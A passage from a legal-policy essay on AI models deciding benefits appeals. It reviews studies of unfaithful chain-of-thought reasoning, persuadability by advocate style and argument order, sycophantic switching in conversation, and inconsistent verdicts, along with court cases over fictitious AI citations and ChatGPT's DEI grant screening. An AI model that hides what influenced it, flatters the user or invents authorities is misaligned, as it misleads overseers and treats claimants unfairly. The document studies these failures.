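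Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty more directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the planted error led to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on easy mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning. Part of that increase could have come from using different kinds of error on different tasks, but when they changed only numbers, the rate was still 16 times higher on hard arithmetic than on easy mathematics.

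These figures probably understate how much the text matters, because a model that spots a planted error and corrects it has also used the text. A small reasoning model carried fewer errors through to its answers, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work. On the easy mathematics, however, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer without remarking on the error, which suggests it did not need the written steps. Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but their result fits the finding mentioned earlier that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was much less performative on hard questions than on easy ones.

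Some questions in an appeal are harder than others. To decide whether the employer had time to respond, the model may have to find the dates of two complaints, a shift change and a resignation in a five-hour hearing and put them in order. If it writes out a timeline, that timeline is likely to contribute to its decision. But the model may judge at once whether one worker can safely look after thirty residents, and the paragraph it then writes on that point is weaker evidence of how it decided.

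Written reasoning is also better evidence that an influence was present than that it was absent. A chain of thought containing "the supervisor wants fewer approvals, so a refusal is safer" gives the agency strong grounds to investigate, but the agency learns much less from one that never mentions the note. This is why Barez and colleagues still recommend using chains of thought to monitor models, while checking them by other means. They estimate that about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of how a model works.

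Written reasons also let people challenge mistakes, even when the reasons are not faithful. If the draft says that the care worker complained once, she can point to her second letter. If it applies the wrong test for good cause, a court can correct it. A decision whose written reasons rely on a false fact or a wrong rule is open to challenge even if the mistake did not cause the refusal.

Written reasoning may become weaker evidence as models improve, because a task that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks studied. Each time an agency changes models, it can check this by having the new model decide a set of old appeals with and without written reasoning. If the results are equally good without it, the agency should not treat the written reasoning as proof of how the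 model decides.

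## Whether models are moved by legal merit or by presentation

Suppose the care worker writes her own letter in plain, slightly muddled sentences, and the home's lawyer replies with three polished pages. A removal test could show that her staffing argument affects the outcome, but not whether the model responds to the law and the facts or to how well each side writes. The difference is important for people who appeal without a lawyer, because they often have good arguments but put them badly.

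A fair judge is open to persuasion but does not simply side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness" and "rigidity". Their experiments measure where language models fall between the two.

### Rival advocates before the same judge

Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals that had split the judges who heard them, since a good argument is most likely to matter in a case like that. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four models then acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 1,200 submissions of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. (The paper calls each of these an argument, but on average they contained nearly four separate arguments.)

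For each trial, a program drew a case and one submission for each side, written by different advocates, and put the submissions in random order. It gave the same prompt to 20 judges, which ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some judges were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning. The judges decided about 24,000 trials in all.

The program assigned sides at random, so over many trials the strength of the cases should cancel out. An advocate that wins far more than half the time must owe this to what it wrote. For two advocates, the measure is

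persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are their numbers of wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 73 trials out of 100 and the other 27, the score is 46 / 200 = 0.23, which is about what Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on its most unequal pair. A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

The judges' scores, averaged over all pairs of advocates, were between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 70 percent of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 percent of trials, depending on the judge. That range was 66 to 79 percent when the judges were the largest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

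The formula counts a lead for either advocate, so luck alone pushes the score above zero. A judge that tossed a coin in 100 trials per pair would average about 0.04. All 20 judges scored significantly higher than that, but an average as low as 0.08 is only about 0.04 above chance.

The strongest advocate was usually GPT-5.1 and the weakest GPT-4o, which is about a year and a half older. If the care worker drafts her letter with an old chatbot and the home's lawyer uses a new one, the difference between the chatbots could decide a close appeal. That would not always be wrong, because a better advocate may find better arguments, and a judge ought to respond to those. Suttle and Lillis don't say what the correct score would be. They say that how much influence is too much is a political question, which depends on how a justice system treats people who are less able to argue.

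### Two reasons for a low score

A judge with firm views of its own would score low because it would often reject the better advocate when that advocate had the weaker side. A judge that could not tell a good submission from a bad one would also score low because it would choose more or less at random. Some of the smallest models scored as low as the most capable ones, so the score alone could not show which were judging independently.

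Suttle and Lillis therefore looked at the results case by case. A judge with its own view of a case should keep favouring the same party, whoever argues for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference for one party in 73 to 87 percent of the cases, depending on the set-up. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had such a preference in only 40 to 53 percent when it used minimal reasoning.

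In another test, each model decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again with a submission by GPT-5.1 arguing against its first decision and no submission from the other side.

| Judge | Average persuadability with both sides arguing | Changed its decision after reading one side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the one-sided test) | 0.11 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 11% |
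| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 93% |

The first five judges look alike when both sides argue, but completely different when only one side does. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large models score low mainly because they form their own views, and the small models because they struggle to compare competing arguments.

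That is probably right about the small models. The result for the large ones is more ambiguous. These cases had divided senior judges, so a model that keeps its first answer 93 percent of the time after reading a strong submission against it may be unresponsive to argument. But the advocates had the same facts as the models deciding the cases, so their submissions could add only reasoning, which a strong model may already have taken into account. Claimants' submissions usually add facts as well. To find out whether its model responds to argument, an agency would have to repeat the one-sided test with submissions that also add facts.

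### Better arguments or better wording

An advocate can win by finding an argument that the other side missed, or by expressing the same arguments more convincingly. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of the submissions with a summary of the arguments from the real case. If content were decisive, the summary should have narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

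Two advocates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, then each argued against a copy of themselves before four different judges, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won 51 to 68 percent of the time across the eight match-ups, so legal content had a small effect. The experiment probably understates that effect, because an advocate as capable as GPT-5.1 can work out most of the arguments from the facts, and the summary could help only with those it had missed. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the summary.

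The number of arguments also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When one side made more arguments than the other, the four Qwen configurations favoured it in 55 to 59 percent of trials, whereas Gemini 3 Pro favoured it in 43 to 45 percent. The care worker's third argument, about the employer's late account, might therefore help her with one model and hurt her with another because it adds to her number of arguments, not because of anything to do with deadlines.

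To compare the models' preferences with people's, Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of submissions, each pair for the same side of the same case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, and about 90 would be expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did. The models also consistently rated GPT-4o the worst, but neither graduate did. The models were evidently responding to something that the graduates did not value. It could be a legal quality that the graduates overlooked or a feature of style, and the graduates agreed too little for their choices to show which.

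### Which side comes last

The order of the submissions has no legal significance, so reversing it tests the effect of presentation alone. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11 percent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and in 58 percent with GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning. Of the 20 judges, three leaned consistently towards the party that came first and five towards the party that came second.

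Some of these changes are noise. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided without any submissions, it gave its usual answer for a case 92 percent of the time. At that rate, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree in 8 to 15 percent of trials, depending on how the unusual answers were spread over the cases. Noise could therefore explain all of the 11 percent of trials in which Gemini changed the winner. It cannot explain the 18 percent in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so, because that model gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time without submissions.

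The order of the evidence can have a similar effect. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Each model gave 720 final ratings of the defendant's guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. The study compared these with ratings by 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. In some runs, the rater also gave a provisional rating after the first passage. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating passage came last.

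| Rater | One rating at the end | Provisional rating first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than the people were. But a provisional rating increased the order effect for all three, which is a reason not to ask a model for a preliminary ruling after it reads the agency's papers and a final one after it reads the claimant's.

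Better instructions did not reliably reduce the effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced it by 0.32 points, but when Bessis and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating, the effect grew by 0.39 points. The models had to answer with only a number, so a model that reasons in writing might do better. An agency could run each appeal several times with the parties in each order, and have an official decide it afresh if the order changes the result.

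### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. It comes partly from training that rewards answers people like. Suttle and Lillis found signs of it in a variation on their one-sided test. They kept the model's earlier decision in the conversation instead of starting afresh, then added a reply from the user containing a submission for the other side.

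Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55 percent of these trials, compared with 11 percent when it read a submission without the conversation. The rate rose by 31 to 59 percentage points across the four Claude configurations. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17 percent to 11 percent at medium reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. The submissions came from the same advocate in both versions, so better arguments probably don't explain Claude's increase.

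This complicates an attractive way to let claimants adapt their arguments, as the court in *Goldberg* wanted. An agency could show the care worker a provisional decision in a chat window and let her answer it. With a sycophantic model, her answer might succeed merely because it came from the user, and the employer would have the advantage if it answered last.

According to Suttle and Lillis, the problem largely disappears when both parties argue in the same prompt, because the model then has no single user to please. The agency could therefore show both parties the provisional decision, collect their replies, and put them in a new prompt with the rest of the file but without the provisional decision. The Claude models in this test date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

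### Answers that do not hold still

Presentation is most likely to change a model's verdict when the model has no settled answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge the same moral dilemmas many times. Changes to the text were most likely to flip a model's verdict on dilemmas where the verdict already varied between identical runs. If the same is true of appeals, an agency can find the ones most sensitive to style and order by rerunning them unchanged and checking which verdicts vary.

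It has to do this with its own model. In the tests by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme described earlier, only 24 of the 500 legal questions produced inconsistent answers from all three models, although each model was inconsistent on at least twice that many. One model may decide an appeal the same way every time while another decides it inconsistently. They also tested o1, an early reasoning model, on 50 of the questions, and it was inconsistent on 14.

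Newer models still have trouble with close comparisons. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judge compared the answers of two closely matched systems, and 21.2 percent of the outcomes changed on an identical rerun. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), an earlier version of *Prompting from the bench*, reports that changing the format of a question could also lead models to wildly different readings of a legal text.

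A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules whose exceptions have exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declared one eligible person ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. In the March 2026 tests, no model approved anyone who did not qualify, so any errors about eligibility went against the applicant. Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 89.7 to 98.5 percent between March and April, although the model's name stayed the same, so an applicant's chances could have depended on the month in which the agency ran her case.

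### What moves human judges

Human judges, too, are influenced by more than legal merit. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites a study of bail hearings in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. American courts use tests of up to thirteen factors to assess consumer confusion in trademark cases, but only two of those factors appear to matter.

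*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested whether judges respond more to legal merit or to sympathy for the defendant. It gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real war crimes appeal. Some judges received a weak precedent favoring the defendant and others a weak precedent favoring the prosecution, and legally irrelevant details made the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

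The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. A model that leaves a supervisor's note out of its reasons does much the same thing. However, the experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

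In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. It decided like the students, strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

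A later pair of experiments used a different kind of case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the result, and this time no sign that sympathy did. Posner and his collaborators later tested AI models on a problem about which state's law applies. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the models were entirely consistent and made no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

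Posner does not conclude that models make better judges. He asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench, and he thinks experienced judges may be right to depart from the rules when following them would be unjust. For a benefits appeal, his results are more encouraging than he acknowledges. The employer is entitled to a decision that does not depend on how likeable the care worker is, and a model that ignores her charm but considers her two written complaints is deciding as the law requires.

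But a judge can follow precedent without responding to merit. The precedent in the war crimes case was weak, so a judge who gave it great weight may have been reacting to the label "precedent". In the refund study described earlier, the recorded outcomes of past cases changed a model's decisions in this way. Problems about which law applies also tend to have one correct answer, whereas "good cause" requires weighing the circumstances, so a model that treated the thirty residents and one worker as a mere appeal for sympathy would be making a legal mistake.

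Some models do respond to emotion. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds and ideologies. The models' early impressions tended to persist, and an emotional statement by the defendant could help or harm him. Being told to play a particular kind of person probably explains part of the difference from GPT-4o, so an agency should be wary of giving its deciding model a personality. The experiments with rival advocates also show that a model that resists a plea for sympathy may still be swayed by a fluent legal submission.

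### Merit where experts disagree

To measure whether better arguments win, someone must first decide which arguments are better. On an easy question, the better argument is the one that leads to the right answer, but this test is hard to apply to a split appeal, where competent judges disagreed about the right answer.

A case's actual result is a poor measure of legal merit, because one judge's vote may have decided it. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with the courts in 46 to 54 percent of cases, about the rate expected by chance, and with one another in 70 to 79 percent. They may have identified the better side, but similar training or a slant in the case summaries would explain their agreement just as well.

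Expert opinion is more useful if there is enough of it. Suppose that one submission in each pair really is better, that each expert identifies it with probability q, and that the experts' mistakes are independent. The formula used earlier for pairs of verdicts then gives their rate of agreement:

q² + (1 − q)² = 100 / 180

This gives q = 2/3, so on these assumptions each graduate was right about two times in three. A majority vote among nine such readers would be right about 86 percent of the time. That figure is optimistic, because real pairs differ in difficulty and readers may share mistakes. Still, a panel could provide a usable standard where two people could not, and an agency could reuse the panel's rankings each time it changed its model.

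A cheaper method is to build the difference in merit into the submissions. Lawyers who disagree about who should win an appeal will still agree that an argument is worse if it relies on a repealed statute or contradicts the evidence. The agency could write a sound version of the staffing argument and a flawed one that relies on a rule covering only hospitals, then put each in both plain and polished prose. With invented results, the care worker's chances might be these:

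| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 58% | 64% |
| Flawed argument | 30% | 41% |

Replacing the flawed argument with the sound one adds 28 points in plain prose and 23 in polished prose, an average of 25.5. Polishing the prose adds 6 points to the sound argument and 11 to the flawed one, an average of 8.5. This model therefore responds about three times as strongly to merit as to style. A claimant with a sound argument in plain prose still does better than one with a flawed argument in polished prose. The first claimant would have good reason to object if polish had raised the flawed argument to 60 percent.

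Some effects of presentation are legitimate. If the care worker lists her complaints by date, any reader will see more easily how long the employer had to respond, and a human referee would also find her case stronger. The agency could reduce the advantage of good writing by having software rewrite both sides' submissions in the same plain style. But rewriting can lose facts, just as summarising can, so each party would have to check the new version of its submission.

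In some appeals, the law will still allow either result and both sides will argue well. Legal merit cannot decide these cases, and the order of the documents should not decide them either. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He was speaking loosely, since Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had tossed a real coin in a custody dispute. The parties can fairly expect a person to choose between the two results for a reason and defend the choice. If an agency's model allows an appeal in half its runs and refuses it in the other half, the agency should give the referee a draft of each decision, because a single draft would hide how close the case was.

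## What this evidence can prove when a decision is challenged

A party who suspects that a machine decided her case usually has only the decision as evidence. In the first court rulings on such complaints, the clue was that the challenged decision cited cases that do not exist.

### Invented cases and the question of who decided

A company that houses adults in care claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. An arbitrator dismissed the claim because the company's association had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice. In *ARIHQ v. CCSMTL* (2026), also known as *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the company and the association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul his award, partly because a generative AI tool seemed to have written it.

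The court accepted that using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment, and that arbitrators may use clerks and research assistants. But the parties had chosen this arbitrator, and in the court's view a party is truly heard only if the person who decides the case hears them. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. The court replied that the claimants only had to show that AI use was more likely than not, and that anyone who looked up the citations would find unrelated cases.

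In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, every authority the arbitrator cited in his own legal reasoning was fictitious, and his other citations appeared only where he summarised the parties' positions. The court inferred that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result, and it annulled the award. It added that an award might survive if AI had played a smaller part or affected a less important issue. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, published a translation of the decisive passages. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case describes it as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

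The court's inference is reasonable, but the arbitrator might instead have read the file, decided for himself that the notice came too late, and used a chatbot only to find supporting law. In that case he would have heard the parties but written bad reasons. His result was not obviously wrong either, since the court rejected a separate argument that the deadline was against public policy.

The High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg was more cautious in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge kept them at the private school, but both sides acknowledged 11 errors in the citations and quotations in his judgment, including a case that does not exist. Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Opperman, called AI the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case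 but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She reconsidered the father's case under the correct law and agreed with the order.

Justice Opperman also wrote that if the true decision-maker had been a machine, the father would have lost his constitutional right to be heard by a court. Her point is about who must hear the case, so it would hold even if a machine could weigh every argument perfectly. The Quebec court came closer to the question of ability when, in listing the risks of AI, it described computer programs as following programmed logic to a predetermined result. That is true of Michigan's fraud software but not of a language model. The court annulled the award because of the delegation, however, so neither ruling decides whether an AI can consider an argument.

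Courts have asked the same question about simpler tools and about people. Canada's Federal Court rejected challenges to visa decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information, because the evidence showed that an officer had decided. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an arbitration award in 1999 as the arbitrator's assistant. The losing company sued. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment, and upheld the award because the parties had agreed to let the assistant do substantive work.

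The strictest ruling so far is the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had relied on six judgments. Three did not exist, and the other three did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The court held that a decision based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome. The Quebec court, by contrast, considered the outcome and concluded that the arbitrator's failure had probably affected it significantly.

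Invented cases are unlikely to remain useful evidence for long. They show that an official relied on an unreliable tool without checking it, but a system that checks its own citations won't produce them. The care worker's draft contains none, so she would need to know what happened inside the agency.

### What a claimant would need to obtain

A court can learn much more from the right documents, as a lawsuit over cancelled research grants shows. In 2025 two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, chose more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) says one of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics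 industry influenced city governments, and its explanation ended in "#DEI".

The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. After the judge ordered a fuller record and allowed the plaintiffs to demand evidence, the government produced about 3,700 more. The court ruled for the grant holders on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, not on the right to be heard. But the evidence also settled whether the applications had been considered. ChatGPT had received only the short descriptions, and the two employees had not read the applications either.

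The judge suspected that ChatGPT had found links to DEI because it inferred that its user wanted them. An expert with access to the same model could test this by asking whether each grant is unrelated to DEI and comparing the answers.

For a similar investigation of her own appeal, the care worker would need:

- notice that a model took part in the decision;
- the exact text the model received, including the agency's instructions and any summary of her case;
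- the model's version and settings;
- logs of the chain of thought, every draft, and the official's changes;
- permission to rerun the appeal on the same version;
- for tests of internal activity, the model's weights, which are the values set during training.

With the exact text, she could measure coverage herself. She needs the discarded drafts because an official could keep generating drafts until one was a refusal. In the closer version of her appeal, the model allows it 62 percent of the time, so a single draft has a 38 percent chance of being a refusal. With three drafts, the chance of at least one refusal is 76 percent (1 − 0.62³).

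The appeal can be rerun only while the old version of the model still exists, and vendors regularly retire versions. An agency should therefore require its vendor to keep each version available until the deadline for challenging decisions has passed. Vendors will rarely hand over their weights, but a court could appoint an expert to run agreed tests on the vendor's own computers. A person who has just lost her benefits cannot pay for any of this, so the agency should run a standard set of tests at her request and let her choose which argument to remove.

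As discussed earlier, the rule against examining an official's mental processes has less force for software, so an agency would have a weaker claim that drafts and chains of thought are confidential deliberations. An agency also cannot adopt a model's output and then disclaim responsibility for it when someone objects. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the government tried to separate the grant cancellations from ChatGPT's answers, but the court treated those answers as the government's own.

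### What current law gives her

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. A referee's signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated a credit score as the decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. A referee who signs a draft after three minutes arguably draws strongly on it too, although a court might distinguish a public official from a lender.

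The CJEU built on SCHUFA in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, which comes close to requiring faithfulness.

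The company did not have to disclose its algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a closed hearing can deal with trade secrets. The judgment, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), suggests that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data. A removal test supplies this kind of information. When the decision-maker is a language model, this information would also be far more useful than a general description of how the model predicts text.

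Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision. These include systems that help public agencies decide who receives essential benefits. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so a claimant should check which rules applied on the date of her decision. Neither law clearly entitles her to rerun the case.

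The United States has no general right of this kind, and its courts have reached different results in due process cases about algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score from a secret formula at sentencing, partly because the defendant could check the answers that went into it and the score did not determine the sentence. In 2017, a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to take a due process claim to trial. Their jobs could depend on performance scores from a private company's secret formula, and they had no way to check whether the scores were correct. The care worker is in a similar position to the teachers if the agency will not tell her what the model received.

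The court in the grants case could demand a complete record because federal law requires judges to review everything a federal agency considered. A state benefits agency follows its own state's procedure, which may not require as complete a record. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that a federal agency using a language model to write regulations must explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. The same explanation would help a claimant appealing an individual decision, but it would describe the system in general, so she would still need the records of her own case.

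### Matching the evidence to the legal question

Suppose the care worker obtains all of this evidence. Each kind is relevant to a different legal question, and each can mislead a court in favour of either side.

| Evidence | Legal question it can help answer | How it could wrongly clear the agency | How it could wrongly count against the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the decision-maker receive her case? | A reviewer counts a bare mention as the whole argument | The referee heard the argument in person, although the model never received it |
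| Removal test | Could the argument have changed the result? | The model reacts to distressing words, not to the legal point | Another argument was enough to win, or no argument could have won |
| Stronger and weaker versions of the argument | Was the decision-maker open to persuasion? | The model responds to an added inspector's report but not to her own evidence | The edited file contradicts itself, so the model distrusts it |
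| Internal activity | What did the model do with the argument in this draft? | A probe detects the argument, but the model made no use of it | An intervention fails for technical reasons |
| Stated reasons | Did the decision answer the central points? | A fluent paragraph had no influence on the result | The argument carried weight, but the draft does not mention it |

None of this evidence shows who made the decision, which is the central issue in the Quebec case. To decide that, a court needs evidence about the official, such as whether he attended the hearing, how long he had the file open and what he changed in the draft.

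The removal test is most useful when a court knows that an argument went missing and has to decide whether this mattered. Suppose the software dropped the staffing argument from the care worker's file, and an expert puts it back and reruns the appeal. Her chance of success rises from 5 to 12 percent in the original version of her case, and from 31 to 62 percent in the closer version. A court that asks whether the result might have been different, as Germany's Constitutional Court does, could set the refusal aside in both versions. A court that requires a different result to be more likely than not could do so only in the closer version.

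Both standards can be too hard on a claimant with a weak case. Under the reasoning in *Osborn*, a person's right to take part does not depend on her chance of winning. If an argument that deserved an answer never reached the agency, a court that accepts this reasoning should order a new decision without asking for a rerun.

### Reaching a finding on the staffing argument

The original version of the appeal, which the model usually refuses, can illustrate how a court might reach a finding. An independent expert confirms that the care worker earned enough to qualify, then runs each version of the file 200 times. The table gives three invented sets of results, with the percentage of runs in which the model allows the appeal.

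| What the expert finds | Model ignored the argument | Model considered and rejected it | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model received | Her letter and both complaints | Her letter and both complaints | Her letter and both complaints |
| Staffing argument removed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Argument as she filed it | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Three months of complaints | 5% | 40% | 9% |
| Three months of complaints and an inspector's finding | 5% | 73% | 70% |
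| Model's reasoning edited to say that the employer had enough time to respond | No effect | Many more appeals succeed | Slightly more appeals succeed |

In the "ignored" column, even a very strong staffing argument makes no measurable difference. With 200 runs of each version, the expert could rule out an effect of more than about four percentage points. The draft's statement that the office considered her concerns would then be worthless as evidence. The agency could still defend the refusal by showing that the referee considered the argument himself, for example with hearing notes that discuss the two complaints. If it has no such evidence, the court should set the refusal aside.

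The results in the next column are consistent with a model that understood the complaint but thought the employer had too little time to respond. Her argument as filed raised her chance of winning, a longer history of complaints raised it much further, and editing the point about time changed many outcomes. These results make it likely that the model considered her argument, though they do not prove what happened in the one draft she received. She might still win her challenge because the written reasons in the draft omit the point that the employer had too little time, and so do not explain why a central argument lost.

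The inconclusive results are harder to interpret because the model clearly responds to the inspector's finding but may not respond to the complaints, since the difference between 5 and 9 percent could be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the margin of error would shrink from about five percentage points to about two, so the expert could probably tell whether the complaints have any effect. If swapping activations between runs also showed that information about the complaints moved the verdict, the court could be more confident that the model used the complaints.

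Sometimes the result is inconclusive because the agency did not keep the text or the model version. A court should hold this against the agency, since otherwise agencies would benefit from deleting their records. If doubt remains even with complete records, that doubt should still count against an agency that relied on the model to consider the argument, because the agency chose the model and could have tested it in advance.

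### Whether a human reviewer solves the problem

An agency could avoid most of this inquiry by proving that a person considered the appeal independently. The Supreme Court of India wants a human involved at every stage of adjudication. *How Large Language Models Work*, guidance from an American association of administrative law judges (NAALJ), lists final decisions without human review as an inappropriate use of AI. It also advises against using AI wherever someone must judge a witness's credibility.

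But a human reviewer may contribute very little. Bennett Moses, in *Artificial intelligence*, treats human involvement as a matter of degree and argues that a judge who barely understands a tool and trusts its output is very close to an AI judge.

The grants case is an extreme example. The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, but someone at DOGE had probably typed his signature. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, but he noticed that some of the explanations showed no connection to DEI. He asked DOGE to spare those grants, and the two employees refused. McDonald reviewed the output with some care, but his review protected nobody because he had no power to change the result.

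In the Indian case, the appeal tribunal had the power to review the decision, but it listed all six judgments in its own ruling without noticing that three of the citations were fictitious. It had apparently engaged with the lower tribunal's decision without checking the citations that supported it.

Reviewers also need enough time. At 240 words a minute, a referee needs three or four minutes to read a two-page draft of 800 words, but more than three hours to read the transcript of a five-hour hearing. The three to five minutes that a Nevada official described would leave time to read little more than the draft, although the referee there has also heard the case.

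These examples show how review can fail, but not how often it does. There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers usually consider the parties' arguments or only the draft. The share of drafts that reviewers change is a poor substitute, because a low figure may mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers aren't reading carefully. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the most that Nevada's contract allows, reviewers who change only 2 percent of drafts catch at most a fifth of the wrong ones.

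An agency could measure how well its reviewers engage with claimants' arguments by leaving winning arguments out of draft decisions. It would take 100 old appeals in which the claimant made a winning argument and write drafts that refuse each appeal without mentioning it. Half of the reviewers would read the draft first, and the other half would read the submission and record a provisional decision before seeing the draft. If the draft-first group restored the missing argument in 15 of 50 appeals and the submission-first group in 40 of 50, the agency would know that its reviewers should start with the submission. The submission-first procedure would save less time than reading the model's draft first, but it would produce a dated record of what the reviewer thought before reading the draft. If the decision were later challenged, that record would be much better evidence than a signature.

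### When should an agency let a model decide?

Some scholars would rule out AI judges altogether. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills needed to find facts, the legal skills needed to assess them and the ability to justify a result. Paar regards these as differences in kind that better models will not remove. Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, cited by Ebrahimi Afrouzi, argue that a machine without empathy cannot respond to the emotions in a case.

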